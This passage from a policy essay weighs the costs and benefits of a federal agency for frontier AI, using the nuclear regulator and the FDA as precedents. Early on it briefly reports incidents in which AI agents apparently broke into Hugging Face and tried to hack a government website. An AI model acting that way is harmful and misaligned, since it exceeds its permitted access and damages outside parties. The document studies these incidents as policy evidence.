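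This counts more heavily against a rule the longer it delays US developers and the smaller their lead. A duty to report accidents takes staff time but doesn't delay models. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. A two-month delay matters a great deal if the lead is three months, but much less if it is two years. Trump's claim of a large lead therefore makes a short delay easier to defend.

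Lifland favors an international agreement on a long slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risks very small and says the American lead is nowhere near that long. A narrow US agency could not secure such an agreement by itself. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but this is far from an agreement to slow down.

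Some rules could help protect the American lead over China. Winter and Bullock want the government to set security standards for AI companies, voluntary at first, because a foreign spy who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of years of American spending. Critics who worry about China have more reason to support those standards than to oppose them.

### Outsiders cannot judge the risk without access

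METR could investigate the July break-in because OpenAI gave its researchers access. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report, although METR states that, apart from redactions the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes both the main findings and what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

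A thorough investigation requires more access than a visit provides. According to The Decoder, METR says independent researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A company can refuse any of these requests. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, concluded after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

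Outsiders sometimes discover problems without a company's help. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote, and Transluce could not compel it to answer. Anthropic has gone further by inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. If every developer did the same and kept doing it, the case for a legal right of access would be much weaker.

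Access may also be less useful to officials than supporters hope. Winter and Bullock, who want more government capacity, concede that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and that the US and the EU struggle to hire AI experts. Even experts may be unable to settle whether a model is safe enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still immature. This objection is much more damaging to an agency that must approve models than to one that investigates accidents, because an investigator can establish what happened without predicting what a new model will do.

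### When would an agency be worth its cost?

An agency pays for itself if the damage it prevents in an average year exceeds its total yearly cost, including what it costs companies and the public. The damage prevented is the damage from a disaster multiplied by the agency's reduction in its yearly probability. The agency therefore breaks even when that reduction equals its yearly cost divided by the damage from a disaster. The figures below are illustrative, and the $300 billion row represents Amodei's "hundreds of billions".

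| Damage from one disaster | Cut in yearly probability needed at a cost of $1 billion a year | Cut needed at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| $300 billion | 0.33 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 100 percentage points | Impossible |

Cutting the annual probability of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.5% to 0.4% would be enough to justify a regime that costs $1 billion a year. If the accidents at stake cost $1 billion each, the same regime would have to prevent one a year on average. The high-stakes argument therefore supports an agency that works on catastrophes, but gives almost no support for having it also handle biased lesson plans or minor frauds. Each new task would need its own justification, which gives legislators a way to recognize mission creep.

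The table doesn't show how much the result depends on the risk without an agency. If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1% a year, a $1 billion regime must remove a tenth of the risk to break even, and a $10 billion regime must remove all of it. If the chance is 0.05% a year, even a perfect agency would prevent only $500 million of expected damage, less than the cost of a $1 billion regime. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because no AI disaster of this size has happened.

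Nobody knows how much an agency would reduce the risk, either. It might require useful tests, or it might check paperwork while the danger developed elsewhere. It could increase the risk if its rules delayed AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. Any estimate of how bad the worst disaster would be is also a guess.

The cost is easier to estimate, but delays can quickly raise it far above the agency's budget and the companies' paperwork costs. Three 60-day holds in a year, each on a model worth $50 million a day to its users, would raise the cost of a $1 billion regime to $10 billion. The agency would then have to reduce risk ten times as much to justify its cost. The critics' prediction that the agency would grow therefore weakens the supporters' case most if growth leads to more delays.

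The calculation therefore favors powers that impose little burden if the risk turns out to be small, such as reporting and investigation. The legislation Amodei proposes goes well beyond these. The government could block both training and releases, and an agency could lengthen the 60 to 90 day wait "substantially". Because those powers are more burdensome, anyone who defends them must claim a larger reduction in risk.

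### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid costly rules for now while rapidly building the knowledge, staff and legal powers to act later. They call this radical optionality. They assume there is a real chance that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that its effects are deeply uncertain and that its military importance will make some government oversight necessary. They argue that waiting for clear proof of danger would leave governments unprepared, because capable institutions take years to build.

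Their first step is to collect information. Companies would publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive details to a secure government office. Employees could warn that office about serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if no one had broken a law. Congress would establish CAISI permanently in law and give it more money, and the government would hire more AI experts than it currently needs. Independent audits would come later. Legislators could also write rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability.

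Winter and Bullock expect most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. They point to a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That estimate leaves out the work needed to prepare the email, though developers already run many of the tests. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so this piece of capacity proved easy to remove.

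They are willing to spend almost any amount of public money on such measures. They would accept a 95% chance of waste because they think a 5% chance of improving the outcome of so important an invention would justify the expense many times over. This reasoning is too permissive for choosing between policies, since supporters of a useless program can also claim a small chance of an enormous benefit. It is more persuasive as a reason to prefer public spending to product delays than as a reason to fund everything.

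AI might make later rules cheaper to follow. LawAI describes a law that would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work. In its example, officials would first have to find a system that could determine whether the law covered a model, with error rates of no more than 1% and a price of no more than $10,000 per check. This could protect small companies from legal bills, but it would not shorten a mandatory waiting period.

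Critics mainly object that an agency that builds capacity will then expand. An office with experts, private data and little to do resembles the one in Ball's story about schools. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously, and acknowledge that new powers might lead regulators to imagine problems to use them on. They reply that reporting duties and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agency. They also leave out wider emergency powers, which are at issue in the bills now before Congress, because a government could use them to punish political enemies.

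Supervision by legislators doesn't answer Ball's concern, because in his scenario they are the ones pressing the office to expand. Limiting the office's powers is a better answer. An office that could only receive reports would have to ask Congress for the power to issue subpoenas or sue, but it would also be unable to investigate a company that hid an accident. A statute could allow compulsory investigations only after defined incidents, such as an escape from a test system or a cyberattack on an outside company.

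The two sides disagree most directly over who should define a frontier model. Ball feared an agency that could change its own threshold, but Winter and Bullock want an agency to have that power because a figure in a statute soon becomes obsolete. Within months of the vote on SB 1047 and its $100 million threshold, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. California's later compromise leaves the decision to the legislature, which is slower but addresses Ball's worry.

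Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory regimes are much harder to change than people expect. They use this to argue against adopting strict rules early, but it also applies to a large staff of experts. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. An agency would then have the idle specialists Ball describes, which is a reason to give it a sunset clause.

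## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a federal AI body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Blake Scholl, the founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power. In September Khanna (2026) repeated the comparison and asked for criminal penalties for releasing an AI model without certification.

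The NRC is a good test of that proposal because it has always had the power to refuse permission. Since it was never a modest agency, it is weaker evidence on whether a modest agency becomes burdensome over time.

### How a reactor gets a licence

Congress created the NRC by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The NRC took over safety regulation in January 1975, and a separate agency took over promotion.

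TerraPower, which Bill Gates chairs, recently went through the first half of the licensing process for a new type of reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Its early talks with the NRC date to 2022, according to C3 News Magazine. The company applied for a construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application for review two months later. According to NucNet, NRC staff published their findings on the plant's environmental effects in October 2025 and on the safety of its design in December.

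A committee of independent experts also advises the NRC on a reactor's hazards. The commissioners must hold a hearing before they decide, even if nobody objects. Opponents can ask for a further hearing on specific complaints. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that these hearings often took years.

TerraPower received its permit in March 2026, but it still needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both stages.

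The companies pay for nearly all of this work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million, about $819 million of which must come from fees. An applicant pays $337 per hour of staff time, or $154 if it wants to build an advanced reactor. Each operating reactor also pays about $5.6 million a year, which for a large plant is less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

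President Trump attacked this system in a May executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accusing the NRC of prolonging its reviews in a way that maximizes fees. But Congress sets the agency's budget, and annual fees have to cover whatever the hourly fees don't. Extra hours on one application therefore mostly shift costs from existing reactors to the applicant. Slow reviews might help the NRC ask for a larger budget later, but that is a weaker incentive than the one Trump described.

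Delay can cost an applicant far more than the NRC's fees. If a company has borrowed $1 billion at 8% interest, waiting another year costs it $80 million in interest, which would pay for about 237,000 hours of NRC staff time.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

The NRC sets maximum radiation doses for workers and the public. It also requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below those limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the ALARA principle is 50 years old and covers hospitals and universities as well as power plants.

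ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, even at very low doses. Under this model, every reduction does some good, so a company that has just halved its workers' exposure could always reduce their risk further by halving it again.

The only limit is the word "reasonably," and what is reasonable depends on cost. Suppose a shield costs $1 million and officials value the exposure it prevents at $600,000. The company doesn't have to install it. If a cheaper design lowers the price to $500,000, the company must install it, even though the plant is no more dangerous than before. Better technology can therefore lead to more protection instead of cheaper electricity.

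ALARA doesn't justify unlimited spending, because officials weigh costs against benefits and at some point stop requiring more. But that point changes, and a company can't know in advance where officials will set it. A legal duty to make AI models "as safe as reasonably achievable" would have the same defect.

Abolishing ALARA would also leave in place the separate rules on accidents, which require the thick containment walls and backup cooling that make up much of a reactor's safety equipment.

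The NRC's demands grew, but they stayed within nuclear safety, whereas the AI office in Dean Ball's story ends up policing school lessons. A law that confined an AI agency to catastrophic risks would prevent the expansion Ball fears, but it wouldn't stop the agency from demanding more and more protection against those risks.

### Did regulation stop American reactors?

The simplest figures look bad for the NRC. According to Trump's order, 133 of the reactors that the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed. Only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

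But the NRC has approved many reactors that nobody finished. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued combined licences for 14 reactors, including the two at Vogtle. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two of the 14 in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and companies never started building ten others.

Slow licensing may have ended some reactor projects. The NRC took about four years to license the Vogtle reactors and nearly nine years to license two at Turkey Point in Florida. During those years, cheap natural gas from shale made new reactors much less attractive.

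A regulator can also stop a technology by making it so expensive that nobody wants to use the licence. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) contains the best-known data on this, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of those built worldwide. It uses each reactor's "overnight" cost, which is what the plant would cost if a company could build it in one night and so pay no interest.

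The study found that the cost of building reactors rose steeply in the United States, much more gently in several other countries, and not at all in some places and periods. American costs were already rising quickly for reactors that utilities began building in the late 1960s, before the NRC existed. Regulation may still have contributed, since the Atomic Energy Commission was tightening its own rules at the time. Because the study compares countries and periods, it can't show how much of the increase safety rules caused.

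*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined the causes more closely by breaking the cost of American plants into components and modeling what had changed in each. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. On recent projects, workers got as little as one-thirteenth as much done as the industry had expected.

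These findings weaken the claim that safety rules explain everything, but they don't fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. A supervisor might be on site because the NRC wants proof that each weld is sound, or because a contractor sent two crews to the same room. Rules that changed during construction were especially costly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC demanded changes to plants that were already half built, so builders had to redo finished work.

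Even if regulation caused a large share of the cost increase, much of the increase would have other causes. Suppose a plant's cost doubled from $2 billion to $4 billion and safety rules caused a third of the rise. Without those rules, the plant would still have cost about $3.3 billion.

American utilities had other reasons to stop building reactors. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and far more slowly afterwards. At 7% annual growth, demand doubles in about ten years, but at 2% it takes 35. Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that never came. They were already cancelling and postponing orders in 1974, before the NRC opened, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

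Interest rates rose as well. A company that borrows $1 billion and repays it after ten years owes $1.6 billion at 5% interest and $3.1 billion at 12%. High rates made every delay more expensive, including those that regulators caused. Because regulation and interest rates multiplied each other's effect on costs, no study can divide the blame between them exactly.

Poor management was a major cause of the delays and cost overruns at the Vogtle nuclear plant. Its builders started construction before finishing the detailed design, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The two reactors were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the first estimate.

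South Korea is the best counterexample to the rise in American construction costs. It repeatedly built a few standard designs, and Lovering and colleagues found that its costs fell over time. France also built standard designs in large numbers, and its costs rose much more slowly than American ones. Both countries regulate reactors, and McDermott notes that ALARA has spread around the world, so the principle alone can't explain why costs rose so much more in the United States. American officials may have applied it more strictly, though. After a long gap in construction, France finished its new reactor at Flamanville 12 years late and at about four times the original cost estimate.

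Scholl's charge is therefore partly right. Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but utilities would have cancelled many of them anyway. People who breathed smoke from coal plants that reactors could have replaced may have been harmed the most. Few people blamed the NRC for this harm, which was less well known than the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Attempts to lighten it

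Congress passed a law in 2019 to make NRC licensing more predictable. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 went further, cutting the hourly fee for advanced reactors by more than half and directing the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's executive order of May 2025 called for a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, limits on fees, staff cuts and a rewrite of the agency's rules.

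The NRC has since issued three construction permits for advanced reactors, all in 2026.

| Project | Application | Permit | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 months |

The NRC's official figures are shorter because it starts counting only when it accepts an application. It reports 14 months for Clinch River, four fewer than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). For TerraPower, it originally planned 27 months, and its staff finished the safety review in about 18. Clinch River also had a head start because its owner already held a permit confirming the site was suitable.

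These waits are still much shorter than the nine years at Turkey Point, although a construction permit settles less than a combined licence does. The approvals are the first for commercial reactors in nearly a decade, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years*.

The new rules can't explain most of the improvement. Mondaq notes that TerraPower got its permit before the NRC had finished writing regulations under the ADVANCE Act. The first major change to reactor rules under Trump's order became final only in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). By then the NRC had issued two of the three permits. TerraPower credited its complete application, its quick answers and the NRC's staff, as well as the 2019 law and Trump's orders.

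Officials went faster while working largely under the old rules, so much of the earlier delay must have come from habit and priorities, which new leaders can change quickly. Later leaders could change them back, so critics who want a lasting improvement have reason to want deadlines in binding rules. In June 2026, the NRC adopted the fee limits but left the 18-month deadline for a later rule.

Some of the newer rules are meant to reduce delay. Contested hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, with a target of about a year for most cases and six months for the simplest. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee of outside experts will focus on new designs and serious safety questions.

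Simplifying the rulebook has itself been a large job. The main licensing proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the American Institute of Physics counts more than 20 other proposed and final rules in response to Trump's order.

The NRC also proposed in July 2026 to drop ALARA. It would keep the existing dose limits and require stronger precautions as a worker's possible exposure approached them. The chairman, Ho Nieh, says in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that the change removes "unnecessary ambiguity" without lowering safety standards. The agency didn't adopt everything Trump wanted, however. He had told it to consider fixed limits based on a different view of radiation, but Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC found too little scientific support for a threshold below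 which radiation is completely safe.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has shrunk. Its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests the equivalent of 2,606 full-time staff in 2027, 18% fewer than in 2018. This counts against the claim that agencies never shrink, but a smaller agency is not always cheaper or safer. The NRC's hourly fee rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because its overheads were spread across fewer staff.

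In *Testimony of Bradley R. Crowell*, Crowell (2026), an NRC commissioner, warned the Senate about the pace of the changes. He said the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. He feared that a focus on new licences would leave too few experts to oversee the reactors already running. He also said the NRC had refused reasonable requests for a few more weeks of public comment to meet "arbitrary deadlines".

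Crowell supports faster licensing, so these warnings are hard to dismiss as hostility to nuclear power. But they are still predictions, since any harm to safety might not appear for years and the three new plants provide no evidence yet because none has started operating.

Faster permits may not lead to more reactors either. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns Clinch River, has announced no construction date and is still negotiating over who will pay. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, hasn't decided whether to build. Both projects would also need operating licences.

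A burdensome regulator can evidently be reformed, but the NRC was 49 years old when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act. Once Congress and two presidents wanted faster approvals, the first permit took only 20 months. Political support took much longer to build, and it grew as data centers increased demand for electricity. Frontier AI developers already have money and access to the White House, so they might get relief from an AI agency sooner.

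### How far the comparison with AI goes

Khanna finds the NRC an attractive template because only a few companies can afford to build reactors or frontier models, and a serious accident with either could hurt people outside those companies.

But delays matter much more in AI. The Long Mott reactors should run for 60 years, so a wait of 20 months is less than 3% of their working lives. A frontier model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so even a regulator as fast as today's NRC could delay its release until it was obsolete.

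Nuclear officials also know much more about what they are measuring than AI officials would. They can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel will get and measure the radiation that reaches a worker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there are no agreed ways to evaluate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the risk that people will lose control of it. Approving models now would therefore depend on officials' judgment even more than ALARA does.

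Fixing a model is usually cheaper than fixing a reactor, because a developer can change the software on its own servers without any construction work. A regulator could often let a developer release a model and demand corrections later. That option disappears once the model's weights are published, because nobody can recall every copy. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for those that stay on a company's servers.

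## The Food and Drug Administration and new medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States. It is the leading example of a regulator that approves products before they are sold, and people who want the government to license AI models often call for "an FDA for AI". Its powers over medicines started small, so it is a better test than the NRC of whether a modest regulator grows.

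### How a safety check became a licence

Congress first regulated medicines nationally in 1906, with a law against adulterated products and false labels. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe. The FDA had at most 180 days to object, and if it didn't, the company could sell the drug.

The next law began as a campaign about drug prices. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on companies that patented minor variants of old drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed it without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under its existing powers, but some doctors had received it for experimental use.

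The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. They also removed the 180-day limit, so a drug could no longer go on sale simply because officials had done nothing.

This history supports the critics' prediction that a regulator's powers will grow. But Congress made each change openly, while the officials in Dean Ball's story stretch a law on their own. The events of 1962 are also relevant to his argument with a reader about whether an existing agency would absorb the pressure after a scandal. The FDA had done its job on thalidomide, and Congress still gave it broader powers, including the power to require proof of effectiveness, which had little to do with the scandal.

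### What a drug goes through now

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which it may start after 30 days unless officials object. A few dozen people usually take the drug in the first trials, and several thousand may take part in the last. In the most reliable trials, researchers randomly assign patients to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The FDA can change or stop a trial at any point.

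The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the review. FDA staff can refuse an incomplete application. They give priority to drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. They weigh each drug's benefits against its risks for the patients who would take it. If they find problems, they write to the company, which can fix them and apply again.

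The FDA now approves most drug applications in the first round of review, with preliminary rates of 76% for priority drugs and 68% for standard ones among fiscal 2024 applications. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) complains that too many drugs the FDA later approves are first turned back, often because of problems at a factory.

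The FDA also lets companies sell some products before they finish studying them, which gives the companies less reason to hurry. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that approves drugs can err by approving a drug that has side effects and doesn't work, or by holding back one that works. Rejecting every drug would eliminate bad approvals, but patients would lose every good drug.

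Officials have more reason to fear a bad approval than a needless delay, because the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion piece against FDA-style control of AI, quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson, who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover". Patients can sometimes reverse this pressure. In 1988, protesters gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to AIDS drugs. Many of them were dying, and they knew which drugs they were waiting for.

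How cautious the agency should be depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the best standard of evidence for different diseases with the usual one, which gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Estimates from an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) illustrate their reasoning. On a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, the side effects of treatment cause an average harm of 0.07 per patient, compared with 0.71 from pancreatic cancer and 0.05 from prostate cancer.

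Suppose companies test 200 drugs for each disease, of which 100 work. A strict test passes 1 of the ineffective drugs and rejects 5 of the effective ones. A lenient test passes 10 ineffective drugs and rejects only 1 effective one. If each drug would have the same number of patients, the relative harm is as follows.

| Disease | Harm with the strict test | Harm with the lenient test |
|---|---|---|
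| Pancreatic cancer | (1 × 0.07) + (5 × 0.71) = 3.62 | (10 × 0.07) + (1 × 0.71) = 1.41 |
| Prostate cancer | (1 × 0.07) + (5 × 0.05) = 0.32 | (10 × 0.07) + (1 × 0.05) = 0.75 |

A lenient test for approving new drugs is better for pancreatic cancer, because untreated patients have so much to lose, while a strict test is better for prostate cancer, where existing treatments work fairly well.

The full model also sets the size of the trial, and includes the harm to volunteers and to other patients who have to wait. For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues calculated that an ineffective drug should have a 23.9 to 27.8% chance of passing, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, they calculated 1.2 to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

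These results depend heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. If only 20 of the 200 drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the strict test would do less harm, 0.84 against 1.40. An easier test might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. The model is a good argument against using one standard for every disease, but it doesn't show that the FDA is too cautious overall.

### Did the 1962 law reduce the number of new drugs?

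Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modeled how many they would have introduced without the amendments, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs annually after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments.

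He then compared the value of the effective drugs patients had lost with the money they had saved on ineffective ones, and found that the losses were much larger. He valued the lost drugs mainly by what buyers were willing to pay, and checked the results against experts' ratings of drugs. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes policymakers' reception of such findings as "exceedingly chilly". The size of the effect was also open to doubt. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law could have made much difference. Peltzman's model explained that fall by market conditions and predicted a recovery, but he had fitted it to only 15 years of data.

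Thalidomide might also have made drug companies more careful even without a new law. Peltzman's comparison with Britain, where doctors had prescribed thalidomide, helps separate this effect from the law's. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His model implied a somewhat larger fall of 66% for the later years. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also dropped drugs that they couldn't afford to test for the American market.

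A more basic objection is that he measured a drug's value by what buyers paid for it. Kefauver had complained that advertising misled doctors, so what buyers paid might be a poor guide to what a drug was worth. The study also left the law's effects on safety to a separate work.

The law probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, though the 5 to 10% figure is much less certain. Testing also became far more expensive. A 1985 Cato Institute article put the cost of developing a drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. That fits Peltzman's later warning that useful rules can favor large companies.

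The number of new drugs eventually recovered. The Washington Examiner cites a count of 46 new drugs approved in 2025, more than the yearly average before 1962, even though companies still have to prove that their drugs work. But the drug industry is much larger now, so this requirement may still be keeping some useful drugs from patients.

The requirement also produced knowledge that companies previously had little reason to pay for. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report by the AI Now Institute, which favors stronger regulation of technology, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. Doctors use that evidence for decades, so a study of the first eight years could count only a small part of its value.

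### More staff and firm deadlines

By the early 1990s the main complaint about the FDA was delay. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. Congress's auditors at GAO found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The number of staff reviewing drugs rose from about 1,300 to 2,300 over roughly the same period.

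The improvement was uneven. Approval times for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20. Approval times for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, moved up and down between 12 and 32 months.

Approvals are still much faster than before the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the current median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. It also says that about 70% of new medicines now win their first approval in the United States, whereas in 1992, 70% went to patients abroad first. The Chamber credits the fees for this entire change, which overstates their effect because drug companies and foreign regulators also changed over those 30 years.

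Staff numbers and deadlines improved together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Recent job losses provide a rough test. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an Endpoints News count of 53 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved in 2025. Reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for these products even though thousands of staff had left. But the count covers only approved products, so it would miss any that stalled or failed because too few staff were available to help.

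The staff losses may be doing more damage now. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November and that companies were finding it harder to deal with. Deadlines can keep decisions on time for a while, but they can't replace the experts who answer a company's questions earlier in the process.

### Did faster approval make drugs less safe?

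GAO also counted the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The share rose from 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law to 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after it. Within those later eight years the rise was much larger, from 1.56% in the first four years to 5.34% in the next four. The FDA objected that, with so few withdrawals, such swings could easily happen by chance.

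Better evidence comes from drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied agency terminations with Lewis, compared 88 of these drugs with 226 others. According to his corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, about 15% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning), compared with 5% of the others.

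This is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result noticeably. FDA officials had already found mistakes in the original figures. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed a follow-up study by Carpenter and others, alleging that the data contained further errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer but also knew its own records well.

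*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years after approval. It found 26.7 withdrawals or new black-box warnings per 100 drugs approved after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it, but couldn't establish that the law caused the increase.

Faster approval may have benefited patients overall even if it caused some harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most about 56,000. That upper limit counted only drugs that companies later withdrew, so it left out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The omitted harm would have to be more than twice that limit to cancel even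 the smallest estimated gain.

If a deadline makes reviewers rush, hiring more reviewers is safer than shortening the deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors argued in 2008, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staff would keep reviews efficient without the added risk. An AI agency could set a fixed deadline and allow one short extension, for which officials would have to give a specific reason.

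### Who pays the regulator?

User fees paid for 7% of the FDA's drug reviews in 1993 and nearly half in 2001, according to the GAO. An agency that depends so much on an industry may become reluctant to upset it. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) describes a 1998 survey by the consumer group Public Citizen. The survey identified 27 drugs that the FDA had approved in the previous three years over the objections of its own reviewing doctors. This doesn't prove that money influenced the decisions, because reviewers can be wrong and managers might have overruled some of them without any fees.

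The fees have two safeguards. A company pays for a review whatever the FDA decides, and Congress doesn't let the agency use fees to replace its ordinary funding for drug reviews. The industry therefore has more influence over the speed of reviews than over individual drugs. But the fees still affected the agency's priorities, because the funding rules made the FDA spend more of its ordinary budget on drug reviews, and work on food and medical devices received a smaller share of the total.

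Congress must also renew the fees about every five years, which gives drug companies a regular chance to bargain over them. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the latest proposed deal as the first in 30 years to become shorter and cheaper, with less hiring. Regular renewal can therefore restrain an agency's growth, though a lapse would leave it short of reviewers.

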